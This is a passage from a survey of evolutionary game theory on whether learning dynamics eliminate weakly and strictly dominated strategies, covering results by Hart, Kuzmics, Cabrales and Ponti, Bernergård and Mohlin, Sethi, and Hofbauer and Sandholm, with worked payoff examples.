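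In a different game, populations of fixed size can still settle away from the backward-induction outcome. Player 1 gets 4 by stopping. If player 1 continues, player 2 can stop, for payoffs of 5 to player 1 and 9 to player 2, or let player 3 move. Player 3's better choice gives player 2 a payoff of 10 and the worse choice gives 0, while player 1 gets 0 either way. By backward induction, player 2 would let player 3 move, so player 1 stops. Roles 2 and 3 can then both drift. Once more than four-fifths of role 2 would stop, role 1 switches to continuing. If fewer than nine-tenths of role 3 would then make the better choice, stopping is best for role 2, and the population can remain where role 1 continues and role 2 stops.

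Hart proved that such equilibria lose their weight in large populations. Suppose the game has a unique subgame-perfect equilibrium, the mutation rate $\mu$ goes to zero, and the smallest population size $m$ goes to infinity while $\mu m$ stays above a positive constant. Then the probability that almost every agent uses the backward-induction choice goes to 1, even at decision points that are rarely reached. The expected share of agents who do anything else is at most a constant times $\mu$. *Evolutionary stability for large populations and backward induction*, a 2006 follow-up, describes the condition on $\mu m$ as a minimum expected number of mutations per generation.

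In the example with B, a column agent who mutates to R in a population of $m$ waits about $m/\sigma$ periods before switching back. In a larger population, each mutant therefore plays R for longer, and more B players get a chance to switch. A mutation among row agents still changes only one agent at a time, whatever the population size. This is why the average share of B falls roughly in proportion to $1/m$.

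Play reaches some decision points only after two separate deviations. Two simultaneous mutations have a probability of order $\mu^2$, but Hart's main step was to show that the mutations can come one after the other. The first mutant may plan a deviation at a point that play doesn't reach, so its payoff doesn't change. That plan disappears only when the same agent is picked at random and mutates to a different strategy. In a population of 1,000 with $\mu=0.001$, this takes about two million periods on average. The second mutation can come from anyone in the other population, so it takes only about 2,000 periods. Selection at remote decision points therefore acts at a rate of order $\mu m$, which is much faster than mutation in large populations.

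Population growth alone does not produce this result. A population late in the game can drift away from its backward-induction choice with a probability of order $1/m$, and this leads selection away from the backward-induction choice at earlier points. Hart's condition keeps such drift from becoming much more frequent than mutations. The conclusion can fail if the mutation rate goes to zero before the populations grow. In Xu's later example, a "centipede-trust game", the equilibria that are best for everyone remain stochastically stable alongside the backward-induction ones even as populations increase to infinity.

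Kuzmics reached Hart's conclusion in Nöldeke and Samuelson's model too, under the stronger condition that $\mu m$ goes to infinity. In that model, every agent can mutate in every period. With 10,000 agents, a mutation rate of 0.001 and mutants who divide evenly between two choices, the chance that no mutant picks a given choice in a period is only about 0.7 percent. Nearly every choice therefore has some users in any given period, so play reaches every decision point and agents who learn hold correct conjectures. The long escape that began with drift in role 3 becomes vanishingly unlikely.

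### Sensitivity to small payoff differences

Hart's theorem seems to conflict with the finding that refusers can survive steady mutation in an infinite population, but the two models assume different responses to small payoff differences. Hart's agents switch to a better strategy with a probability that doesn't fall towards zero as its advantage shrinks, so one low offer among a thousand affects responders as much as a thousand low offers would. Under the replicator dynamics, the strength of selection is proportional to the advantage. Hart noted that large populations might weaken selection in such models, because a single agent has little effect on anyone's average payoff.

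Kuzmics (2011), in *On the elimination of dominated strategies in stochastic models of evolution*, turned this difference into a general test for large populations whose agents play best replies to current behavior, with some randomness. The test is based on how sensitive the learning rate is to small payoff differences. Kuzmics proved that if this sensitivity exceeds a cut-off that depends on the number of players, $n$, the dynamics eliminate every weakly dominated pure strategy in the long run in every $n$-player game. If the sensitivity is at or below the cut-off, they fail to do so in at least one $n$-player game.

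The game with T and B shows how such a cut-off can arise. Suppose the populations are very large, and an agent who could gain $\Delta$ by switching does so with probability $\sigma\Delta^a$ when given the chance. A smaller $a$ makes agents respond more strongly to tiny gains. Playing R lowers an agent's payoff by 1, so selection removes it quickly and its share settles at about $\mu/(2\sigma)$. T's payoff advantage over B equals this share. Selection therefore removes B at a rate of order $\mu^a$, while mutation brings it back at a rate of order $\mu$.

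If $a$ is less than 1, selection wins when mutations are rare. With $a=\tfrac12$ and $\mu$ equal to one in a million, for example, $\mu^a$ is a thousand times as large as $\mu$. If $a=1$, both forces shrink together, and B satisfies

$$\mu\left(\tfrac12-b\right)=\sigma\cdot\frac{\mu}{2\sigma}\cdot b,$$

which gives $b=\tfrac13$ whatever the mutation rate. If $a$ exceeds 1, mutation wins and B approaches half the population.

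The condition on $a$ becomes stricter with more players. With three players, a weakly dominated strategy may do worse than its alternative only when both opponents choose rare strategies. Its disadvantage is then of order $\mu^2$, so selection acts at a rate of order $\mu^{2a}$ and overcomes mutation only if $a<\tfrac12$. With $n$ players, the condition is $a<1/(n-1)$ by the same reasoning. Agents therefore eliminate weakly dominated strategies for any number of players only if their response to a gain hardly depends on its size.

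The proportional response of the replicator dynamics corresponds to $a=1$, the value at which elimination begins to fail in two-player games. Hart's agents correspond to $a=0$. Neither assumption is obviously right for people. Someone who compares exact average payoffs will notice an advantage of one in a thousand, but someone who judges from a few noisy experiences probably won't.

### Shocks that hit whole strategies

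In all these models, individuals mutate independently, so the effects of mutations average out in a very large population. But a change in the law or in demand can affect everyone who uses a strategy at once. In *Stochastic Replicator Dynamics*, Cabrales (2000) added such aggregate shocks to the replicator dynamics for games with any finite number of players and strategies, extending Drew Fudenberg and Christopher Harris's model of two-by-two games.

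Cabrales proved that strictly dominated strategies still die out under these shocks if the shocks aren't too large. Without mutation, and with every strategy present at the start, the share of any strategy that fails iterated strict deletion goes to zero with probability 1. With mutation, the long-run expected share of such a pure strategy goes to zero as the mutation rates do, provided the rates remain comparable in size. The share may still be large at times, because a series of favorable shocks can help a bad strategy. Unlike the results on stochastic stability, Cabrales's results do not require the aggregate shocks to become vanishingly small.

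The theorems cover only strict dominance, and the log-ratio argument explains why they can't extend to weak dominance. Suppose each strategy has its own independent shock, with standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for strategy $i$. In the version of the model where payoffs are numbers of offspring, and without mutation, the log ratio of two strategies rises at the average rate

$$u_i-u_j-\tfrac12\left(\sigma_i^2-\sigma_j^2\right).$$

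The last term appears because variable growth compounds more slowly than steady growth with the same average. Small enough shocks can't outweigh the payoff difference under strict dominance, but under weak dominance that difference may vanish while the effect of the shocks remains.

In the game with T and B, suppose the shocks have a standard deviation of 0.2 for T and 0.1 for B. B then has a permanent advantage of $(0.04-0.01)/2=0.015$. If the shocks to the column population are small, R dies out and T loses its only payoff advantage. From then on the log ratio of T to B falls at an average rate of 0.015, so T disappears and B, the weakly dominated strategy, takes over the row population.

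The way agents learn also affects how shocks enter the equations. Cabrales derived a slightly different equation for agents who abandon strategies whose payoffs are too low and copy others. *Imitation dynamics with payoff shocks* later found that, in another imitation model, dominated strategies die out when the noise is low but may survive forever when it is high.

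## 2000 to 2019: iterated deletion, mechanisms and markets

Economists use iterated deletion to design games as well as to analyze them. In implementation theory, a planner wants an outcome that depends on people's preferences but doesn't know them. The planner therefore writes the rules of a game, called a mechanism, whose solution is the desired outcome whatever the preferences are.

Cabrales and Ponti (1996), in a draft of a paper published in 2000, note that a planner can achieve only a narrow range of goals if honesty must be a dominant strategy, and a far wider range if players carry out iterated deletion of weakly dominated strategies. They quote Tomas Sjöström, who designed a mechanism in 1994 that relies on such deletion: "With enough ingenuity the planner can implement 'anything'." But if weakly dominated strategies survive among people who learn by trial and error, such a mechanism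 may produce an outcome the planner didn't want.

### A mechanism that rewards agreement

In Sjöström's mechanism, at least three people each report their own preferences and those of two neighbors. Anyone whose report about a neighbor differs from the neighbor's own report gets nothing. A person's report about herself affects her payoff only if the others' reports contradict one another wherever they overlap. In some of those cases honesty gives her a higher payoff, so lying about herself is weakly dominated. Once everyone is honest about themselves, lying about a neighbor is strictly dominated. The mechanism needs only one round of weak deletion followed by one of strict deletion, and even theorists who distrust repeated weak deletion accept that.

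Cabrales and Ponti (2000), in *Implementation, Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies and Evolutionary Dynamics*, examined what happens if players learn instead of reasoning this way. In their main example, three players divide one unit of a good. Player 3 most prefers a share of 1/3 if she is type 0 and 1/2 if she is type 1. The planner wants to give her 1/2 if she is type 0 and 1/3 if she is type 1, so she has a reason to hide her type. All three players know her type, and each reports it to the planner.

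Suppose that she is of type 1. The payoffs are then as follows:

- Players 1 and 2 each get nothing if their report differs from player 3's. A player whose report matches hers gets 1/4 if all three report type 0, and 1/3 otherwise.
- If players 1 and 2 agree, player 3's report doesn't affect her own payoff. If they disagree, she gets 1/2 by telling the truth and 1/3 by lying.

Let $y$ be the share of the population in role 3 that tells the truth, and let $x$ be the corresponding share in each of the other two roles, which we assume start out alike. Under the replicator dynamics,

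$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{y}{1-y}=\frac{x(1-x)}{3},\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{x}{1-x}=\frac{7y-3-x(1-y)}{12}.$$

The first equation has the same problem as the one for responders in the ultimatum minigame. Selection against lying depends on how often players 1 and 2 disagree, so it weakens as they learn to agree.

The game has two components of equilibria. In one, players 1 and 2 always tell the truth and player 3 does so at least half the time. In the other, players 1 and 2 always lie and player 3 tells the truth at most three-sevenths of the time. Cabrales and Ponti proved that every interior path of any payoff-monotone dynamics ends in one of these components, and that some paths end in each.

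If half of the players in roles 1 and 2 and a tenth of those in role 3 start out honest, the equations above lead to the false component, and honesty in role 3 rises only to about 22 percent. If half of the players in every role start out honest, the equations lead to the right component. Everyone in roles 1 and 2 becomes honest, but about 20 percent of the players in role 3 continue to lie. Players in roles 1 and 2 then get nothing in a fifth of encounters, and their average payoff is about 0.27 instead of the 0.33 the planner intended.

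The full mechanism has the same weakness. For every combination of preferences, true or false, some interior paths lead to a consensus on it. The 1996 draft shows that making people more sensitive to small payoff differences may not help. Disagreement dies out exponentially, so the total pressure towards honesty is still finite if growth rates respond to the square root of a payoff difference, or even its tenth root. By contrast, Kuzmics's results show that in populations with steady mutation, a square-root response is enough to eliminate weakly dominated strategies from every two-player game.

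### Mutation and the designer's options

Cabrales and Ponti then added a small, equal rate of mutation to all three roles. They assumed that half of the mutants in roles 1 and 2 are honest, and that a share $b$ of those in role 3 are. In the false component, as mutation becomes rare, the forces on honesty in role 3 balance when

$$5y^2-(1+7b)y+3b=0.$$

This equation has real solutions below three-sevenths only if $b$ is less than about 0.022. The false consensus can therefore survive mutation only if nearly all the mutants in role 3 lie. If 1 percent of them are honest, there is a stable point at which about 3 percent of role 3 tells the truth. Unequal mutation rates relax the condition. If a tenth of the mutants in role 3 are honest, lying survives in that role when its mutation rate is about twice that of the others. If half are honest, no amount of mutation sustains the false component,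 because mutation itself pushes role 3 out of it.

The component where players 1 and 2 are honest has a stable point for every $b$, but mutation doesn't make player 3 fully honest. When the mutants are evenly divided in every role, she still lies roughly 28 percent of the time in the limit of rare mutation.

Cabrales and Ponti proved that under best-reply dynamics, where agents revise at a constant rate and always switch to a best reply, every interior path of the general mechanism leads to full honesty, the outcome the planner wants. In the example that started with only a tenth of the agents in role 3 honest, honesty becomes the better choice for players 1 and 2 after about half a unit of time. *Higher Order Game Dynamics* describes another class of learning rules that carry out one round of weak deletion followed by strict deletion, which is what this mechanism requires.

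A designer would therefore want to know how people learn. Cabrales and Ponti cite experiments by Chen and Tang on two other mechanisms. In those experiments, models of learning from one's own payoffs fitted the data better than a generalized form of fictitious play, in which players best-reply to past behavior. The expected motion of the better-fitting models follows the replicator dynamics. These results are a warning for designers, but they come from different games, and Cabrales and Ponti call for experiments on mechanisms like Sjöström's.

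The planner could also make honesty matter more often. Suppose that in one encounter in a hundred, the planner ignores the reports of players 1 and 2 and gives player 3 the share she claims to prefer. Honesty then always earns her at least $1/600$ more than lying, so it strictly dominates. But the planner imposes the wrong division in those encounters, and the correction is slow. Starting from the false consensus with 22 percent honesty, honesty in role 3 takes almost 600 units of time to pass three-sevenths. By then honest players in the other roles would be so rare that a real population would need newcomers to start the switch.

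### A price war that selection can finish

In some games, selection does carry out many rounds of deletion. Cabrales and Ponti mention the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma and the centipede game, and say theorists had no framework to explain why these differ from games in which selection fails to complete even one round.

Bernergård and Mohlin (2019), in *Evolutionary selection against iteratively weakly dominated strategies*, gave sufficient conditions under which regular payoff-monotone dynamics eliminate strategies that do not survive a sequence of deletions of weakly dominated strategies. Under the same conditions, these dynamics also eliminate strategies that do not survive iterated deletion of strictly dominated strategies. Bernergård and Mohlin applied the conditions to first-price auctions and to Bertrand duopolies, in which two firms compete by setting prices.

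A small duopoly shows how selection can succeed. Two firms have no costs and can charge 1, 2, 3 or 4 for a product that one customer will buy. The firm with the lower price makes the sale, and the firms split it if their prices are equal. The table gives a firm's own payoff.

| Own price | Rival charges 4 | Rival charges 3 | Rival charges 2 | Rival charges 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
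| **3** | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

A price of 3 weakly dominates a price of 4. Once 4 is deleted, 2 weakly dominates 3, and once 3 is deleted, 1 weakly dominates 2, so only a price of 1 survives.

Let firms from a single large population meet in random pairs, and let $x_p$ be the share that charges $p$. The following argument works for any payoff-monotone dynamics with continuous growth rates:

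1. A price of 3 earns $1.5x_3+x_4$ more than a price of 4. If firms charging 3 or 4 remain common for an unlimited total time, 4 vanishes relative to 3. Otherwise both prices become rare. Firms charging 4 then sell almost nothing, while those charging 1 earn at least 0.5, so 4 vanishes relative to 1.
2. A price of 2 earns $x_2+0.5x_3-x_4$ more than a price of 3. The last term could protect 3, but it becomes negligible if 4 has vanished relative to 3. In the other case, both 3 and 4 are already rare, and 1 beats them both. A repetition of the first step then removes 3.
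3. A price of 1 earns $0.5x_1-x_3-x_4$ more than a price of 2. Since 1 beats both 3 and 4 by a fixed amount once they are rare, their combined share eventually falls below half of $x_1$. From then on, 1 gains on 2. Its share can't return to zero, so the pressure against 2 accumulates without limit.

Refusing low offers survives in the minigame because low offers disappear, and a refuser who meets a high offer already earns as much as possible. Here, dominated prices cannot survive this way at any step. Prices of 3 and 4 earn the same only when the rival charges less, so that neither price makes a sale, and some other price then earns strictly more. At the last step, a price of 2 does worse than a price of 1 against a rival charging 1, the price that is taking over.

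If the four prices start with equal shares under the replicator dynamics, firms charging 1 at first earn less than average, and a price of 2 spreads to about 62 percent of firms between times 5 and 6. A price of 1 overtakes it at about time 9 and reaches 99 percent at about time 20.

Qin, Hehenkamp and Stuart (1999), in *Economic natural selection in Bertrand and Cournot settings*, had already proved that convex monotonic dynamics on a finite set of prices converge, under a weak condition, to the lowest initial price above marginal cost. This result excludes a weakly dominated equilibrium in which price equals marginal cost. If marginal cost is 0, two firms charging 0 are in equilibrium because neither can earn anything by raising its price alone. But a price of 1 never earns less than a price of 0, and it earns more whenever the rival charges a positive price. The share of firms charging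 1 therefore never falls relative to the share charging 0, and the presence of firms charging 1 is enough to eliminate the price of 0.

The same table describes a first-price auction between two bidders who each value an object at 4. A winner who bids $b$ earns $4-b$, so a bid of 0 corresponds to a price of 4 and a bid of 3 to a price of 1. Selection leads both bidders to bid 3.

### From the working paper to the published conditions

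In the working paper *Evolutionary Selection against Iteratively Weakly Dominated Strategies*, Bernergård and Mohlin (2017) gave conditions under which convex monotonic dynamics select against such strategies. They applied these conditions to finitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas and to the p-beauty contest, in which the winner is the player whose number is closest to a given fraction of the average. The published version covers the wider class of regular payoff-monotone dynamics and applies the results to price competition and first-price auctions.

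In the duopoly, a mixture that charges 3 with probability 3/4 and 1 with probability 1/4 strictly dominates a price of 4. Against a rival who charges 4, the mixture earns 2.5 and a price of 4 earns 2. Against any other price, the mixture earns a positive payoff and a price of 4 earns nothing. By Hofbauer and Weibull's theorem, convex monotonic dynamics therefore eliminate 4 directly. Payoff-monotone dynamics in general need not favor the components of a mixture over a strategy the mixture dominates, as the square-root example showed. The argument above avoids this problem by comparing 4 with one pure strategy at a time.

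### Auctions in which dominated bids survive

Second-price auctions are a harder case for selection. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is weakly dominant. Suppose one bidder values the object at 6 and bids either 6 or 4, while the other values it at 3 and bids either 3 or 5. Each cell gives the high-value bidder's payoff first.

| | Low-value bidder bids 3 | Low-value bidder bids 5 |
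|---|---|---|
| **High-value bidder bids 6** | 3, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **High-value bidder bids 4** | 3, 0 | 0, −1 |

Overbidding hurts the low-value bidder only against a rival who underbids, and underbidding hurts the high-value bidder only against a rival who overbids. Once either mistake disappears, the other no longer hurts the bidder who makes it.

Under the replicator dynamics, the shares of honest bidders in the two populations grow at the same rate, the product of the shares of underbidders and overbidders, so their ratio stays constant. If 80 percent of high-value bidders and 50 percent of low-value bidders start out honest, all the high-value bidders end up honest, but only 62.5 percent of the low-value bidders do, and the rest continue to overbid. The outcome is still efficient because the object goes to the person who values it most, but the winner pays 5 instead of 3 whenever the rival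 overbids. An economist who inferred the low-value bidders' valuations from their bids would also be wrong.

### Whether the order of deletion matters

Theorists often trust a solution by iterated weak deletion more if it doesn't depend on the order of deletion. Østerdal (2003), in *Iterated weak dominance and subgame dominance*, studied games with "transference of decisionmaker indifference". In these games, whenever one player is indifferent between two of her strategies, given what the others do, everyone else is indifferent too. Deleting only some of the weakly dominated strategies in each round then leads to essentially the same result as deleting all of them, though it may take further deletions to get there.

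Sjöström's example lacks this property, since player 3's report can determine whether the others get anything even when it doesn't affect her own payoff. The order of deletion still makes no difference there, because lying by player 3 is the only strategy that can be deleted at first, and all later deletions are by strict dominance.

Sobel (2019), in *Iterated weak dominance and interval-dominance supermodular games*, examined games in which players' strategies have a natural order and higher choices by some players encourage higher choices by others. For a broad class of finite games of this kind, Sobel deleted weakly dominated strategies from the ends of the range and proved that the highest surviving strategies form a pure equilibrium, as do the lowest. Sobel also gave conditions under which these bounds don't depend on the order of deletion. This is one of Sobel's examples:

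| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

M weakly dominates D, and no other strategy is dominated at first. L strictly dominates R once D is gone, and U is the best row once R is gone too. Every order of deletion leads to (U, L), where both players get 3.

A population can nevertheless stay far from that outcome. Suppose that 80 percent of the row population starts with D and 10 percent with each of the other rows, while 10 percent of the column population starts with L. Under the replicator dynamics, L dies out before M gains much on D. In the limit, more than 85 percent of the row population plays D, and both players get 1. The row player can get at most 1 against R, so no third strategy eliminates D the way a price of 1 eliminates higher prices in the duopoly.

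If every order of deletion gives the same result, a designer has an unambiguous solution, but this does not guarantee that people will learn it. In a population, the relevant order is the one in which strategies become rare, which depends on payoffs, starting shares and the speed of learning. In Kohlberg and Mertens's three-row game, whether row B or row M is deleted first determines whether column L or column R survives. Under the replicator dynamics, both B and M disappear, and the column population generally keeps using both L and R.

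In *Weak Dominance*, Hillas and Samet (2014) proposed a form of deletion that comes closer to this behavior. It removes the combinations of strategies in which a weakly dominated strategy earns strictly less than the strategy that dominates it, rather than removing the dominated strategy altogether. In Sobel's game, the first step would remove the combination of D and L but leave D available against R. Weibull's theorem on weak dominance implies a similar restriction on selection, that D and L can't both persist.

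## 2000 to 2026: learning rules that reverse the standard results

In most of the models discussed so far, strictly dominated strategies die out and weakly dominated ones can survive. This pattern depends on how the model treats two strategies that earn the same payoff. Under the replicator dynamics, a tie leaves the ratio of their shares unchanged. Some learning rules still shift the ratio during a tie, and others respond to a near-tie as strongly as to a large difference. Such rules can eliminate weakly dominated strategies, or allow even strictly dominated ones to survive.

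### Scores that gather speed

The replicator dynamics can describe players who keep a score for each strategy, continually add the strategy's current payoff to it, and choose each strategy with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The log ratio of two strategies' shares then equals the difference between their scores, which changes at a rate equal to the difference between their payoffs.

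*Higher Order Game Dynamics* examines players who go one step further and add up the running totals too. The payoff difference then determines the acceleration of the gap instead of its speed. In the ultimatum minigame, where $x$ is the share of high offers and $y$ the share of responders who accept low ones, the second-order replicator dynamics are

$$\frac{d^2}{dt^2}\ln\frac{y}{1-y}=1-x,\qquad \frac{d^2}{dt^2}\ln\frac{x}{1-x}=2-3y.$$

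Suppose both gaps start with zero speed. The speed of the responders' gap at time $t$ is the total of $1-x$ up to that time. It is positive as soon as anyone has made a low offer, and it never falls, because $1-x$ is never negative. Even if low offers disappear, the gap keeps growing at the speed it has reached, so refusing dies out. Low offers then become profitable, and the population ends at the subgame-perfect equilibrium $S$.

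Under the ordinary replicator dynamics, a population that starts with 90 percent high offers and 30 percent accepters ends with 68 percent of responders still willing to refuse. Under the second-order dynamics, from the same starting point, the responders' gap reaches a speed of about 0.12 within three units of time. This speed raises the share of accepters past two-thirds after about 13 units, even though hardly any low offers remain.

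The general theorem covers every finite game and dynamics of second or higher order. All weakly dominated strategies become extinct on any interior path that starts at rest, whatever the opponents do. In the second-order case, the share of a weakly dominated strategy falls at least as fast as $e^{-ct}$ for some positive $c$, and the share of a strictly dominated strategy falls at least as fast as $e^{-ct^2/2}$, apart from lower-order terms. *Higher Order Game Dynamics* illustrates the result with the entry-deterrence game, where the monopolist's threat to fight disappears.

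The theorem can fail without the condition on initial speeds. If the responders' gap in the example starts with a speed of 0.2 towards refusing, the pressure from low offers can't cancel it, so the gap keeps moving in that direction and refusers take over the whole population. The theorem still holds with a small initial bias, but how small the bias must be depends on the game and the starting shares.

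The same momentum explains why the theorem covers only one round of weak deletion. *Higher Order Game Dynamics* gives an example in which the competitor has a third option.

| | Share the market | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Enter** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Stay out** | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Third option** | −1, 0 | 1, 3 |

Staying out strictly dominates the third option. Once the third option is gone, sharing weakly dominates fighting, but until then fighting can be very profitable. Suppose 80 percent of competitors start with the third option and 10 percent with each of the others, while monopolists are evenly divided between sharing and fighting. By the time the third option has nearly vanished, fighting has gained so much speed that it takes over, and competitors stay out. The dynamics therefore guarantee only one round of weak deletion followed by iterated strict deletion, the procedure Dekel and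 Fudenberg derived from players' doubts about one another's payoffs.

It is less clear that anyone learns this way. Summing payoffs twice gives an experience from time $s$ a weight of $t-s$ at time $t$, so the oldest experiences count most. *Higher Order Game Dynamics* acknowledges that this may seem counterintuitive, since models of learning usually discount the past. It also offers an interpretation based on imitation, where people copy a strategy at a rate that depends on its total payoff since the beginning. These totals start at zero, which justifies starting the dynamics at rest.

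If people compared average past payoffs rather than totals, refusing would still die out in the example, but much more slowly, because the influence of the early low offers would fade in proportion to $1/t$. The share of accepters would take millions of units of time to pass two-thirds. Even with totals, the share of low offers falls below one in $10^{60}$ before it recovers. In a real population, this would mean that nobody was making low offers. Responders would stop refusing, but someone would have to reintroduce the low offer before it could spread among proposers.

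### Exact and nearly exact best replies

Best-reply dynamics, which Itzhak Gilboa and Akihiko Matsui introduced in 1991, eliminate weakly dominated strategies from every interior starting point. Because agents revise at a constant rate, no share can fall faster than $e^{-t}$, so every strategy present at the start remains present at any finite time. A weakly dominated strategy is never a best reply while every opposing strategy is in use, so nobody switches to it and its share falls exactly as $e^{-t}$.

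The argument doesn't apply to a population that starts on the boundary. If all offers are high, accepting and refusing are both best replies, so every state in $N$ can persist. *Refined best reply correspondence and dynamics* (Balkenborg, Hofbauer and Kuzmics, 2013) studies rules for choosing among tied best replies. Among other conditions, a rule must always select at least one best reply, and if it selects a strategy at states approaching a limit, it must also select that strategy at the limit. The refined best-reply correspondence is the smallest such rule. It keeps only strategies that are best replies throughout some open set of nearby states. Refusing fails this test at every point of $N$, because it is worse than accepting whenever any offers are low.

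*The refined best-response correspondence in normal form games* (Balkenborg, Hofbauer and Kuzmics, 2015) shows that in two-player games, the refined best replies are the ordinary best replies of a modified game in which certain pure strategies have slightly lower payoffs. In the minigame, the modification lowers the payoff to refusing, which makes refusing strictly dominated.

*Higher Order Game Dynamics* objects that agents who follow the refined rule must know what they would earn in nearby states as well as in the current one. Even the ordinary rule requires agents to detect arbitrarily small payoff advantages. A common way to relax this requirement is the logit rule, under which agents choose each strategy with a probability proportional to the exponential of its payoff divided by a noise level $\eta$. They nearly always choose the best reply when payoffs differ by much more than $\eta$,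 but choose almost at random when payoffs differ by much less.

This change reverses the result for the minigame. With $\eta=0.05$, the logit dynamics have a stable state near $N$ in which about one offer in 22,000 is low and almost exactly half of the responders would refuse it. With $\eta=0.1$, the only stable state is close to $S$. Lower noise lets refusing persist because it makes low offers rarer much faster than it improves responders' ability to notice them. In the limit as the noise vanishes, half of the responders would still refuse in the stable state near $N$, although the exact rule eliminates refusing.

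### Copying anyone who did better

*Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (Loginov 2019) studies a rule that needs much less information. An agent observes one other person and copies that person's strategy if it has just earned more than the agent's own. The agent doesn't know which opponent the other person met, and the size of the difference in earnings doesn't affect whether the agent switches.

This rule isn't payoff-monotone. Suppose one strategy earns 10 against itself and nothing against a second strategy, which always earns 3. If 40 percent of the population uses the first strategy, it earns 4 on average. But 60 percent of its users earn nothing and are ready to copy the second strategy, so the first one declines despite its higher average payoff.

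Loginov nevertheless proved that the rule eliminates every pure strategy removed by iterated deletion of strategies that are strictly dominated by other pure strategies. If one strategy strictly dominates another, its users earn more against each type of opponent. When the payoffs of the two strategies are compared, the dominating strategy is more likely to have the higher one. It is also at least as likely as the dominated strategy to do better than any third strategy. The dominating strategy therefore always has the higher growth rate.

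Weakly dominated strategies can survive, as in Loginov's example of a single population whose members play one another. The table gives the row player's payoff.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strategy 1** | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Strategy 2** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Strategy 3** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Users of strategy 2 have a reason to copy strategy 1 only when they observe someone who has just used it against strategy 3. Strategy 3 is strictly dominated and dies out quickly. If the three strategies start with equal shares, strategy 2 ends with about 42 percent of the population.

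Loginov suggests that a similar proof works for weak dominance if we first remove all strictly dominated strategies. The claim needs a further condition, because weakly dominated strategies can survive this rule even in games without strictly dominated ones. Suppose we change one payoff so that strategy 3 earns 3 against itself. Strategy 3 is then a best reply to itself, so no strategy is strictly dominated. But if it starts with less than half of the population, most of its users still earn nothing, and it dies out. From equal shares, strategy 2, which is weakly dominated, now ends with about 37 percent of the population.

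### Trying every strategy once

When people judge strategies by a few trials, even strictly dominated strategies can survive. In *Stability of Equilibria in Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, Sethi (2000) analyzed a rule that Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein had proposed in 1998. Newcomers try each strategy once, each time against a new random opponent, and keep the strategy that gave the best result. The share of players using strategy $i$ changes at the rate $w_i$ minus that share, where $w_i$ is the probability that strategy $i$ gives the best result.

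Sethi's main example is a game of voluntary exchange. The table shows the row player's payoff.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strategy 1** | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| **Strategy 2** | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| **Strategy 3** | 0 | 3 | 6 |

Strategy 1 earns exactly 1 more than strategy 2 and 2 more than strategy 3 against every opponent. But a newcomer faces a different opponent in each trial. Suppose nearly everyone uses strategy 1 and a small share $\varepsilon$ uses the others. The trial of strategy 1 almost always earns 2. If the newcomer meets one of the rare opponents while trying strategy 2 or 3, that trial earns at least 3, so the strategy looks better than strategy 1. This can happen in either of two trials, so a share of about $2\varepsilon$ of newcomers adopt a dominated strategy. Dominated strategies are therefore about twice as common among newcomers as in the existing population, and $\varepsilon$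 grows.

The equilibrium in which everyone uses the dominant strategy is therefore unstable. The only other rest point is asymptotically stable, with 52 percent of the population using strategy 1, 28 percent strategy 2 and 20 percent strategy 3. In Sethi's simulation, a population that started with 98 percent using strategy 1 moved quickly to this mixture. The average payoff is higher in the mixture, about 3.4 instead of 2, because the dominated strategies benefit the opponent.

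The effect requires enough chances for a misleading comparison. A two-player prisoner's dilemma has only one dominated strategy to try, and defection takes over. With three players, a single trial of cooperation involves two opponents, either of whom might cooperate. In Sethi's three-player example, about 28 percent of the population continues to cooperate even though defection strictly dominates cooperation.

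Sethi proved more general sufficient conditions for instability. With at least three players, a symmetric strict equilibrium is unstable if, whenever one opponent deviates, some other strategy earns more than the equilibrium payoff. With two players, the condition requires at least two such strategies for each deviation by the opponent. Strict equilibria are always asymptotically stable under payoff-monotone dynamics, but not under sampling dynamics.

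The condition for three or more players applies to many experiments on public goods. Suppose each unit contributed returns $\beta$ units to every member of the group, with $\beta$ below 1. Keeping everything is then strictly dominant. But if $\beta$ is above one half, a person who contributes one unit when someone else does too gets back $2\beta$, which is more than the unit contributed. Contributing nothing is therefore unstable under sampling, which agrees with the positive contributions that experimenters often observe. Sethi points out that altruism could also explain them.

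More trials do not always restore the standard result. Sethi reports that in a slightly modified three-player game, the dominated strategy can survive even when newcomers try each strategy twice. Newcomers who take very large samples would learn the dominant strategy's true advantage, but this contradicts the assumption that people know little.

### A twin that is always slightly worse

Sethi's newcomers confuse luck with quality. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, showed that strictly dominated strategies can survive even when agents know the exact current payoffs of the strategies they compare. They considered dynamics that meet four conditions:

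- Continuity: a small change in payoffs or shares has only a small effect on the motion.
- Positive correlation: whenever the population is moving, strategies' growth correlates positively with their payoffs.
- Nash stationarity: the population rests only at Nash equilibria.
- Innovation: if the state is not an equilibrium and an unused strategy is a best reply, some agents adopt it.

For every dynamic that meets these conditions, there is a game in which a pure strategy strictly dominated by another pure strategy survives from most starting points. The replicator dynamics fail the last two conditions because imitation can't introduce an unused strategy. The exact best-reply dynamics aren't continuous.

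If a population converges under these dynamics, it converges to a Nash equilibrium, which excludes strictly dominated strategies. Hofbauer and Sandholm therefore needed a game in which the population cycles forever. Under two common families of dynamics, this happens in a version of rock-paper-scissors where losing lowers a player's payoff by more than winning raises it. They then added a fourth strategy in two steps.

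In the first step, the new strategy is an exact twin of scissors and always earns the same. Under the Smith dynamic, agents consider a strategy at random and switch with a probability proportional to its advantage over their current one. When scissors and its twin are doing well, both attract the same number of newcomers, however many users each already has. When they are doing badly, each loses users in proportion to its size. If $s$ and $w$ are the two shares and $\lambda$ is the rate at which their users leave,

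$$\frac{d}{dt}(s-w)=-\lambda(s-w).$$

The two shares become equal as the population cycles. Under the replicator dynamics, their ratio would never change.

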